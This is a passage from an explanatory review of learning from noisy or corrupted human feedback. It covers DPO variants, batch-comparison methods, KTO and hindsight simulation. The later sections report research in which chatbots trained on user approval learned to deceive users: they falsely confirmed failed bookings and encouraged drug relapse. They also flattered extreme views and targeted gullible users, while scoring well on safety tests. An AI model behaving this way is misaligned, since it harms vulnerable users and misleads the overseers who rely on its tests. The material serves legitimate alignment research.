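| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
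| Corrected loss | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The corrected loss and IPO both did better with 20% flips than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The large gap between DPO and the corrected methods with 40% flips is more convincing. Unbiased DPO's lead over the corrected loss is small, and on summaries with 40% flips both reached about 77%.

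Other researchers found the corrected loss less useful. In Liang and colleagues' test on summaries, Mistral-7B with 40% of judgements flipped reached 49.6% with DPO, 52.6% with the corrected loss and 75.8% with ROPO. In Cao and colleagues' main test, which added no flips, Llama-3-8B reached 37.3% with the corrected loss, 40.8% with DPO and 44.1% with RE-PO. The settings may be part of the reason, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best ones for every method. Each team also reports the best overall results for its own method, so the ranking is uncertain.

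RE-PO is sensitive to its settings. On Mistral-7B, it raised the score from 28.5% to 35.5% when every annotator's estimated reliability started at 90%, but to only about 31% when it started at 99%, 75% or 55%. The dataset didn't record who gave each verdict, so the method treated all of them as coming from one person.

Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, a collection with 227 identified annotators who often disagree. RE-PO improved on DPO by 3 points on Mistral and 4.4 on Llama. It rated most annotators as reliable and gave a smaller group less weight. The scores come from an automatic judge of general response quality, so they don't show whether the smaller group was careless or held different views.

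### A public-health test

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests DPO-PRO on a problem with moral stakes. The nonprofit ARMMAN runs a mobile health programme for mothers. Its health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week to keep mothers engaged, so the programme has to choose which mothers to call.

In the experiment, a planner describes a priority in ordinary language, such as focusing on young mothers with low incomes. A language model turns this into a reward function, and a separate program uses it to allocate the calls. The researchers trained the language model on comparisons between pairs of reward functions. These comparisons are hard because a reward function's effect appears only after a program has followed it for a while.

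Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO handled noisy comparisons better than DPO and earlier robust versions, across a range of priorities. It performed about as well as an existing method that repeatedly simulates and revises each reward function, and cost much less to run. This matters to a nonprofit that can't send sensitive data to a large commercial model.

The test used a simulation based on ARMMAN's programme, and another language model made the comparisons. The uncertainty in those comparisons was about which function matched the planner's instruction. Health workers or mothers might have disagreed about the instruction itself, but the test included none of their judgements, so DPO-PRO could not have accounted for that disagreement.

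### Over-optimization without a reward model

A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its labels. Optimizing a policy too hard against the second model's scores lowered the policy's scores from the first model, an effect researchers call over-optimization.

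DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might avoid the problem. The 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues left open whether it does, though it mentioned a slight decline in performance late in training. The paper's early evidence on unfamiliar material was encouraging. When a model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts was asked to summarize news articles, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a model trained with a reward model and PPO.

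In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third direct method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. As the models moved away from the reference policy, their summaries first got better and then worse. With a weak penalty (low β), the best results often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

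The smallest model declined most, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reward models also fitted these results well. This is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because a simple quadratic curve fitted about equally well.

The study also found no clear relation, among models of the same size, between how accurately the implicit reward predicted people's choices and how good the summaries were. Developers who watch this accuracy, or the DPO loss, could miss the point at which the responses get worse. A penalty on length didn't prevent the decline, so longer summaries weren't its only cause.

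Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to responses that nobody has compared. Suppose the chatbot could also give response C, which advises talking to the husband first, and that verdicts on A and B are evenly split. The DPO loss is then minimized as long as A and B remain equally likely, whether each has a 50% chance or C takes nearly all the probability. An 80% split fixes a different ratio between A and B, but still leaves C's probability unconstrained.

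In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three direct methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. A reward model's score for C is also a guess, and may be too high. But with a reward model, the penalty applies to the responses the policy generates, so C gains probability only if its score is high enough, and designers can inspect that score.

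Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. Whether it helps or hurts seems to depend on the task. In the film-review experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, with 40% of the judgements flipped, DPO scored 0.88 and the method using a reward model scored 0.78.

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models and used them to pick the best of 20 responses from the starting model. On Llama-3.2-3B without added flips, DPO did better on dialogues (85% against 80%) and the reward model did better on summaries (79% against 72%). With 40% flips, both scored 70% on dialogues, and the reward model's lead on summaries grew to 13 points. Results for a smaller Qwen model were similarly divided between the two tasks. However, choosing among 20 responses puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it, so this comparison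 probably understates how prone reward models are to over-optimization.

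## Comparing whole policies instead of scoring single actions

DPO treats a whole response as one action. This suits a chatbot, because its next state is the conversation so far plus the words it has just written. On the helpline, an alert may reach the caller in time or too late. Training the assistant can't change those odds, and its next choice depends on which happens. Zhang and Ying note that the formula behind DPO holds only if a decision has no later steps or every action has only one possible result.

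Two algorithms from 2024, BSAD and the zeroth-order policy gradient, handle decisions with several uncertain steps without training a reward model. In both, people compare complete runs, meaning everything that happened from one point to the end. BSAD uses these comparisons to choose between actions, while the zeroth-order policy gradient uses them to choose between two slightly different versions of the whole policy.

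### Working backwards from the last decision

Suppose the helpline assistant makes two decisions: whether to alert a responder, and then what to tell the responder. People can't compare alerting with silence fairly until the assistant gives good briefings, because a justified alert with a bad briefing may turn out worse than no alert. BSAD (batched sequential action dueling), from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, therefore settles the last decision first. In each situation that can arise there, it works as follows:

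1. It picks a leading action at random from those that could still be the best, given the verdicts so far.
2. It picks as challenger the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the leader.
3. The agent takes each of the two actions in M runs, and makes any later decisions in the way BSAD has already settled.
4. A person looks at both batches and says which went better on average.
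5. BSAD repeats this until one action's win rate against every other action exceeds one half by more than the margin of error.

Once every situation at that step has a winner, BSAD moves back one step. During the earlier steps, the agent steers towards situations it has rarely seen, so that they also get enough comparisons.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of verdicts. By a standard bound, it takes about 47 verdicts to show with 95% confidence that an action is the better of two if it wins 70% of comparisons, and about 740 if it wins 55%. BSAD's own margins are wider, because they must hold for all situations at once, but close comparisons still need far more human verdicts than easy ones.

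### How much harder comparisons are than rewards

The paper proves that BSAD finds the best policy with any chosen level of confidence, provided the batches are large enough. It also gives an upper limit on the number of runs, which grows in proportion to both the number of situations and the batch size, and with the cube of both the number of actions and the number of steps. The limit also grows with 1/g², where g is how far the best action's win rate exceeds one half. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only about doubles the limit.

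Limits for agents that receive numerical rewards have much the same form, but use the difference in average reward instead of g. The researchers conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from rewards. In a small simulated test, BSAD did about as well as Q-learning, which received the true rewards.

BSAD's limit still differs by some large factors from that of the reward-based algorithm the paper cites. It has an extra factor of the number of actions squared, which is 16 for four actions. It also depends more heavily on the situation that is hardest to reach. If the agent can reach that situation in at most 1% of runs, BSAD's limit contains a factor of 10,000, while the other contains a factor of 100. These are worst-case guarantees, so the real difference may be smaller, but rare situations are often the ones that matter morally.

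Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their method keeps every reward function that roughly fits people's answers so far. People compare a new run with one fixed run only when those functions disagree about the new run, so the number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function may be, not on how many runs the agent needs. This saves a great deal of human effort, but the method still learns a reward function, whereas BSAD gets a comparable guarantee without one.

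### When the better action loses most comparisons

BSAD compares batches because single comparisons can favour the worse action. In the paper's counterexample, one action always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 10 a tenth of the time and slightly less than 1 otherwise. If that lower reward is 0.9, the second action is better on average, at 1.81, but it loses nine out of ten single comparisons.

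In a small batch of M runs, the risky action wins if it earns the 10 at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.9^M, or 19% for two runs, 34% for four and 52% for seven. The researchers tested BSAD on a version of this problem, and it settled on the wrong policy with batches of two and four but the right one with larger batches.

The ethical version reverses the lottery, pairing a frequent small benefit with a rare disaster. Suppose the assistant can offer an anxious caller a breathing exercise or put the caller in a queue for a human. In 99% of cases the exercise is slightly better, because the caller doesn't have to wait. In the other 1%, the caller is in danger, and if the assistant offers the exercise, nobody finds out. Count the queue as 0, the small benefit as +1 and the disaster as −1,000. The exercise then averages 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, even though it is judged better in 99% of case-by-case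 comparisons.

When batches are compared, the exercise wins only if its batch contains no disaster. The table shows how often this happens and how many verdicts are needed for 95% confidence. The verdict counts use the same bound as before and assume that the observed win rate equals the true one.

| Cases per batch | Exercise wins | Verdicts needed | Cases in total | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
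| 1 | 99% | 8 | 16 | Exercise |
| 69 | 49.98% | 69 million | 9.6 billion | Queue |
| 100 | 37% | 103 | 20,600 | Queue |
| 200 | 13% | 14 | 5,600 | Queue |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8 | 8,000 | Queue |

The exercise starts to lose at 69 cases, but only barely, so a usable batch has to be much larger. Beyond a certain size, larger batches waste cases. In BSAD's experiments, the number of runs it needed also fell and then rose as batches grew.

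With a batch size of 1, BSAD would stop after about eight verdicts with high confidence in the wrong action. Its stopping rule accounts for random error in the verdicts but can't correct for asking the wrong question. The proof gives a safe batch size, but this depends on the size of the worst outcome and the difference between the actions' averages, which designers seldom know beforehand.

### Outcome feedback on rare harms

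This problem remains even if reviewers wait to see what happened, as long as they judge one case at a time. They would approve the exercise 99 times for every disapproval, and a learner that scores approvals as +1 and disapprovals as −1 would give it an average of 0.98. The disapproval records that something went wrong but not how badly.

Designers who know the stakes can restore the missing severity by setting b and c by hand. With b at 1 and c at 1,000, the threshold formula requires 99.9% approval, which the exercise does not reach. Comparing batches lets reviewers weigh the disaster themselves, so nobody has to choose these numbers in advance.

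The batch must, however, be large enough to contain the harm. A policy that causes harm in one case in q starts to lose the comparison when the batch has about 0.7 × q cases, which is 693 for one in a thousand and about 6,900 for one in ten thousand. The BSAD paper argues that judging a batch is not essentially harder than judging a single run, as long as the batch isn't "unbearably large". That seems reasonable for ten short replies. But comparing two batches of 200 helpline conversations means reading 400, and a tired reader may judge by the typical conversation and overlook the harmful one. A helpline could divide the reading among many people, have each flag serious harm, and ask someone to compare the totals.

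However the labour is divided, some callers may be harmed before BSAD rejects a dangerous action. Even with batches of 200, the size in the table that leads to the right choice with the fewest callers, the assistant gives the exercise to 2,800 callers before BSAD rejects it, and about 28 of them come to serious harm. Designers should learn about such harms from past records or simulations where they can, and rule out an action they already have reason to fear.

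### Nudging all the weights at once

BSAD keeps separate counts for every situation, so it suits problems with a short list of situations. The zeroth-order policy gradient works on any policy with adjustable numbers, including a neural network. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates the direction of improvement by trying out nearby policies, without calculating any derivatives. One update has five steps:

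1. Choose a random direction v of length 1 and nudge the weights θ a distance μ along it, to θ + μv.
2. Let the current and the nudged policy each complete N runs, and pair them up.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the nudged policy's run.
4. Convert each share into a difference in value. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is ln [p / (1 − p)]. Average the differences over the pairs.
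5. Move the weights by α × (d/μ) × (average difference) × v, where d is the number of weights and α the step size.

The helpline policy weighs risk to the caller against the caller's privacy, with both weights at 1. If v is (0.6, −0.8) and μ is 0.5, the nudged policy has a weight of 1.3 on risk and 0.6 on privacy, so it raises more alerts. If 60% of people prefer its run to the original policy's in a single pair, the difference in value is ln (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. With α at 0.1 and two weights, the step is 0.1 × (2 / 0.5) × 0.405 = 0.162 along v.

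| | Current | Nudged | If 60% prefer the nudged version | If 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on risk | 1 | 1.3 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Weight on privacy | 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.13 |

As with the ordinary policy gradient, one step can't show which weight mattered, but the changes to a weight that doesn't matter cancel out over many random directions. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the true slope. People judge whole conversations, so nobody has to work out which of several decisions led to a good or bad ending.

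The conversion in step 4 also lets the method succeed on BSAD's counterexample when people compare single runs. In nine pairs out of ten, a narrow majority prefers the safe action's run, and in the tenth, almost everyone prefers the risky action's run. After conversion, the one near-unanimous vote outweighs the nine narrow ones. This works only if many people judge each pair, because a single person's vote is equally one-sided whether the wider preference is narrow or near-unanimous.

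### Convergence and a test on a windy grid

Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a stationary policy, where small changes make little difference. This may be only a local optimum, so a much better policy could exist further away. The remaining error has three parts. The first is inversely proportional to the number of updates. The second falls roughly with the square root of the number of judges per pair, and the third with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving either one takes about four times as many judges per pair or pairs, respectively.

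The nudge must be small enough to give a good estimate of the slope at the current policy. But the update divides by the nudge's size, μ, so making it too small magnifies errors in the votes.

The total number of verdicts needed for the guarantee grows with the eighth power of the number of weights, so doubling the number of weights multiplies that total by 256.

The experiment used a grid of 25 squares, about half of which held a random reward or penalty. The agent took 20 steps, and each move had a 40% chance of going the opposite way. Simulated judges compared the runs. Every method received the same number of runs and verdicts.

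| Method | Average return of the final policy |
|---|---|
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | 1.94 |
| The same, changing a few weights at a time | 1.91 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 |
| Online DPO, with new comparisons at each update | 1.71 |
| DPO | −4.13 |

Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the lead over PPO is slight. The margins also seem to cover only repeated tests of the final policies, not repeated training runs. DPO did badly partly because its penalty kept it close to a poor reference policy, which is a weakness of both the set-up and the method.

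Training on a grid of 25 squares took 1,000 updates, each using 1,000 pairs and 1,000 judges per pair, or a billion verdicts in all. At ten seconds per verdict, that is about 1,400 years of full-time work. In a variant with differently behaving judges, cutting the panel from 1,000 to 100 hardly changed the final result but made training less steady, and it would still require about 140 years of work. Zhang and Ying suggest replacing the people with AI judges or reusing verdicts from earlier updates. Using AI judges would bring back a learned predictor of human verdicts, with the weaknesses of a reward model.

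### What unreliable judges do to each method

BSAD's proof assumes a judge who never errs about which batch has the higher average. Random flips are the least serious violation of this assumption, because they leave the winner unchanged and only raise the number of verdicts needed, by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2e)² as for the corrected DPO loss.

Bias is worse because it leads BSAD to the wrong answer with full confidence. If reviewers notice only half of the disasters in a batch, the exercise starts to lose at 139 cases per batch instead of 69. If the harm falls on someone the reviewers never hear about, it doesn't lose at any batch size.

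BSAD works backwards from the last step and never returns to a step it has settled, so if people's standards change during training, the policy's last decisions follow the old standard and its first ones follow the new. If people have no settled preference between two actions, BSAD may compare them forever. The researchers assume that each situation has a single best action, and suggest setting a minimum difference when that assumption fails.

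Wang and colleagues (2023) prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify even when people compare single runs without error. For example, the breathing exercise would be the better choice if its rare failure lost 5 points instead of 1,000, but error-free verdicts on single cases would split 99 to 1 either way. Some inconsistency is useful because people disagree more about small differences than large ones, so their rate of disagreement indicates the size of the difference. Comparing batches recovers the same information because one large loss can outweigh many small gains.

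The gradient method depends on this pattern of disagreement, so it requires the correct formula linking value to votes. Even a modest flip rate can cause an error if the formula omits it. Suppose the nudged policy's run is better by 1 point in 80% of pairs and worse by 7 points in the other 20%. Its true average advantage is 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, the vote for the better run falls from 73% to 68% in the 1-point pairs, which converts to 0.78 points instead of 1. In the 7-point pairs, it falls from nearly unanimous to 90%, which converts to only 2.2 points instead of 7. The estimated average is then 0.62 − 0.44 = +0.18, so the policy moves in the wrong direction. Including the flip rate in the formula would correct this, but adding more judges would not.

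Flips shrink large differences more than small ones, so they especially hide rare harms. The method has this weakness even without flips, because a larger loss can't change a vote that is already unanimous. In their experiments, Zhang and Ying also limited every vote share to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the estimates finite, which caps any loss at 6.9 points. The exercise would then appear to average 0.99 − 0.07 = +0.92, and the policy would learn to offer it. To reject the exercise, the method would have to detect a loss of 99 points, which would take about 10^43 judges per pair.

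### When nobody knows the formula

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, remove the need for the formula. Their method uses the votes only to find which version has the majority, then takes a step towards that version. The size of the step doesn't depend on the margin. They tested the method on two simulated robots, a runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged robot called Hopper. The judges followed either the Bradley–Terry formula or a straight-line formula, while the older method always assumed Bradley–Terry.

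| Method and robot | Formula right | Formula wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order gradient, HalfCheetah | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| Majority vote, HalfCheetah | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| Zeroth-order gradient, Hopper | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Majority vote, Hopper | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The majority method doesn't use a formula, so its columns show only the results for two kinds of judge. With the wrong formula, the older method scored 22% lower on HalfCheetah and 8% lower on Hopper. Both methods scored far higher than PPO with a reward model, which scored 9 on HalfCheetah and 195 on Hopper with the right formula. PPO's policy got higher scores from the reward model, but the robots moved worse than before training.

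These tests also needed far fewer verdicts than the grid. Although the policies had about 6,000 weights, each update used only one pair of runs and 101 simulated judges, which came to about 100,000 verdicts across all updates. The robots had already learned to imitate an expert, and their movements involve little chance, so one run is a good guide to how a policy behaves.

However, the majority method ignores the size of the differences, so BSAD's counterexample applies to it too. In the paper's own example, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability x; otherwise, it earns 5 a fifth of the time and nothing the rest. The second policy averages 1 + x, so it is always better, but with error-free judges it loses most single comparisons until x exceeds 0.375. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the threshold is 0.277. Larger batches lower the threshold, but Zhang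 and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

The older method can account for the size of a harm if the formula is right and the harm isn't too extreme. The newer method doesn't need the formula, but its batches must be large enough to show the harm. For rare disasters, designers are probably safer relying on batches, because people can at least check whether a batch contains one.

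### A separate vote on harm

Another option is to ask people separate questions about helpfulness and harm. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026), people vote on which run was more helpful and on which was less harmful. They also judge whether single runs are acceptably harmless. The policy then maximizes helpfulness subject to a minimum average level of harmlessness.

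The method enforces the minimum with a weight, λ, on harmlessness. Each update improves helpfulness plus λ times harmlessness. λ rises when the policy is below the minimum and falls, though never below zero, when the policy is above it. Designers set the minimum and training adjusts the weight, so they don't have to guess in advance how much helpfulness to give up for a given amount of safety.

Liu and colleagues prove that two versions of this method approach the best policy that meets the minimum, not just a local optimum. The proof covers policies that store a separate number for each action in each situation. The first version estimates the advantage of every action in every situation, and the second uses random nudges. In a simulation with 10 situations and 4 actions, the first did nearly as well with 64 judges per question as with 256. The second needed more judges, and with only 16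 it learned a markedly worse policy.

Separate votes keep everyday convenience from outweighing safety, but the minimum applies to an average, so a policy can meet it despite rare harms. If a harmless case scores 1 and a disaster 0, the breathing exercise scores 0.99 and would pass even a minimum of 0.95. To exclude it, the designers would have to set the minimum above 0.99 and have enough cases to tell 0.99 from 1. Both versions assume a known formula for converting votes into values, so errors in that formula also affect the measure of harm.

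## Chatbots trained on simulated user approval

Most of the methods so far assume that a person's verdict may be noisy or biased, but that the agent can't influence the person who gives it. A chatbot can, because it talks to the person who will judge it. It can flatter them, hide a mistake, or talk them out of a request it failed to carry out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) call feedback "gameable" if harmful means like these can win approval. They trained chatbots on such feedback to see what the chatbots would learn.

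### Learning from a thumbs up or a thumbs down

Chatbot users seldom compare two replies. At most they click thumbs up or thumbs down on one, which DPO can't use directly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method designed for such single labels. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

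Like DPO, KTO has an implicit reward but no separate reward model. For a reply y to a prompt x, the implicit reward is

r = ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own replies, which is its Kullback–Leibler distance from the reference policy. Training maximizes the average of

λ₊ × σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs up

λ₋ × σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs down

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much approvals and disapprovals count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. A thumbs up makes the reply more likely and a thumbs down makes it less likely.

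The size of each KTO step is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when σ is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when σ is 0.05 or 0.95. A label that strongly contradicts the policy therefore has little effect, whereas DPO gives such labels the most weight. This may be why *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes KTO as resilient to noise. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better.

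KTO normally learns from a fixed collection of labels. Williams and colleagues repeated it in rounds, so that each round used on-policy data:

1. The current chatbot holds one conversation from each of 160 starting points per environment.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They discard the rest.
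4. The chatbot makes one pass of KTO training on these labels, and the new version starts the next round.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model from 2024 that had already been through safety training. The same model usually played the user too. The simulated user's ratings are the verdicts in this experiment rather than predictions of someone else's, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense.

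The researchers chose KTO as a stand-in for whatever method a company might use. An earlier method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### What the chatbots learned

The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts in all.

| Setting | Why approval is misleading | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
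| Therapy talk | The user wants to hear that a harmful habit is acceptable | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The user can't see that the booking failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on risky actions | The risky action feels good at first | To play down the danger |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

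Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. An earlier version of the paper (Williams et al., 2024) reports that the share of harmful replies to gameable users rose to 100% on the most dangerous therapy topics.

In one conversation, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose wanted a small dose before a food critic's visit, and the chatbot called this a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection would hardly matter. It also confirmed a restaurant booking even though the booking system had returned an error and an instruction not to give false information.

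Some of this behaviour carried over to new settings. A chatbot trained only to advise on risky actions also consistently lied about bookings. Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became harmful.

### Singling out 2% of users

Every user in these first experiments was gameable. That is plausible for bookings, since no user can see that the request failed, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into gameable and non-gameable ones. A short profile with each message described the user either as gullible and dependent on the chatbot or as independent.

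Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. The researchers illustrated this with two copies of a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered to help the "independent" copy explore the causes of his anger, but told the "gullible" copy that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

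The other 98% of users did not cancel out this minority's influence because the policy chooses an action for each state, and the state includes the user's profile. It can therefore learn to flatter gullible users, who approve of flattery, and not the others, who disapprove. Training only on extreme ratings can also amplify a minority's influence. If the top sixteenth of conversations is selected from one common pool and gullible users give the highest ratings, their conversations could make up almost a third of that selection despite being only 2% of the pool.

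The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to do this even faster. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

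Such mistakes would make a small minority harder to target. If 2% of users were gameable and the rates stayed the same, 93% of the harmful conversations would be with people who disapprove. The helpline's threshold formula also applies here. If flattery gains b with a gameable user and loses c with anyone else, its expected gain exceeds its expected loss only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds c / (b + c). A chatbot that can't be this certain does better by behaving well with everyone.

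### Safety data that improved only the test scores

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training as one remedy. They took two public collections of comparisons between replies and labelled the better replies thumbs up and the worse ones thumbs down. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

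It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. In the table, lower scores are better. The first test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much the user's attitude to a piece of work changes the chatbot's feedback on it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

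| Chatbot | Flattery in answers | Flattery in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

In these tests, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users looks no worse than the original, and the one trained with safety data looks safest. The tests contain no profiles of gullible users, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer could add such profiles, but would have to guess which cue triggers it, and that cue might be a detail such as a favourite colour.

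Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either. When the researchers had a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

### Filtering with a judge model

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the rejected replies as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

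In the booking setting, the filter backfired. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking system failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Users eventually discover a false confirmation, but someone who gives up on the festival may never learn that the system failed.

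The judge missed much of this subtle steering, although its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user counts as deception. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. For example, the judge might pass three replies to a smoker: firm advice to quit, plain sympathy, and a remark that one cigarette is understandable. If users rate the last one highest, training makes the chatbot more permissive, and it may then give replies more permissive than any the judge let through.

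### Why more verdicts make the problem worse

The error in gameable feedback, unlike a random flip, depends on what the agent does, so it can rank bad actions above good ones. Suppose users approve of honest advice about smoking 40% of the time and of encouragement to smoke 70% of the time. If approval scores +1 and disapproval −1, honest advice averages −0.2 and encouragement +0.4.

More data only makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer, as with badly chosen rewards on the helpline. Correcting for flips would make this worse. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, the correction would widen the gap between the two averages from 0.6 to 0.75.

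The share of misleading verdicts also grows during training. An honest chatbot receives few approvals for flattery because it rarely flatters. As it learns to flatter, these approvals make up more and more of its data. KTO resists isolated wrong labels, but this does not help when the wrong labels are consistent and the policy is moving towards the behaviour they reinforce.

Users can also corrupt feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's replies.

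### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem before chatbots of this kind existed. In its model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

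The first result is that no agent can learn reliably if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any world has a mirror world in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, but the best policy in one is the worst in the other.

| Reply | Observed approval | True value if approval is accurate | True value in the mirror world |
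|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A chatbot that always flatters loses nothing in one world and 0.3 per reply in the other, and for a chatbot that is always honest the losses are reversed. Choosing between the two at random loses 0.15 per reply in both worlds, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Designers usually know which world they are in, since nobody seriously thinks the chef should take heroin, but they have to give the agent that knowledge through something other than the approvals.

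Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose well. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which at most two states are corrupt and the agent tries to infer the true rewards, but it can still end up in the wrong state forever. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it gets only 1% of the reward it could have had. An ordinary agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that an inflated reward is wrong.

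Richer feedback can solve this. Suppose the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states, and at most q states give corrupted information. The agent can then learn the true rewards if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states (for example, three states when q is 1). With more than 2q observations, the accurate ones always outnumber the corrupted ones, so the majority is right.

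A user flattered by a chatbot judges it during the conversation, while a reviewer who reads the transcript, or the same user a week later, judges it from outside. For bookings, one person with access to the error log would be enough to provide that outside judgement.

However, the guarantee holds only if corruption depends on where the judgement is made, not on what is being judged. If all reviewers prefer confident prose, or none of them can see the harm, they will all make the same error. The judge model in Williams and colleagues' experiments was also an outside observer, but it missed some kinds of harm, and every conversation it let through was still ranked by the user's ratings.

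For agents without richer feedback, Everitt and colleagues propose optimizing less hard by choosing at random among all the states with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the agent loses at most about 6% of the possible reward. This method suits rare sensor faults better than flattery, because flattery can win approval in many conversations.

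### Judging after the consequences are visible

The most promising reply to gameable feedback is to ask for the verdict later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who judges advice on the spot has to predict its consequences, and the chatbot can distort that prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the judge a simulated outcome first. In their main experiment it works like this:

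1. A simulated shopper with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see their features.
2. The shopper buys one of them or nothing.
3. A world model, here a language model that simulates what happens next, reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The shopper compares this experience with another one and says which was better.

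The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and used them with either DPO or a reward model and PPO. For the baseline, they left out the third step. They scored true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

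| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
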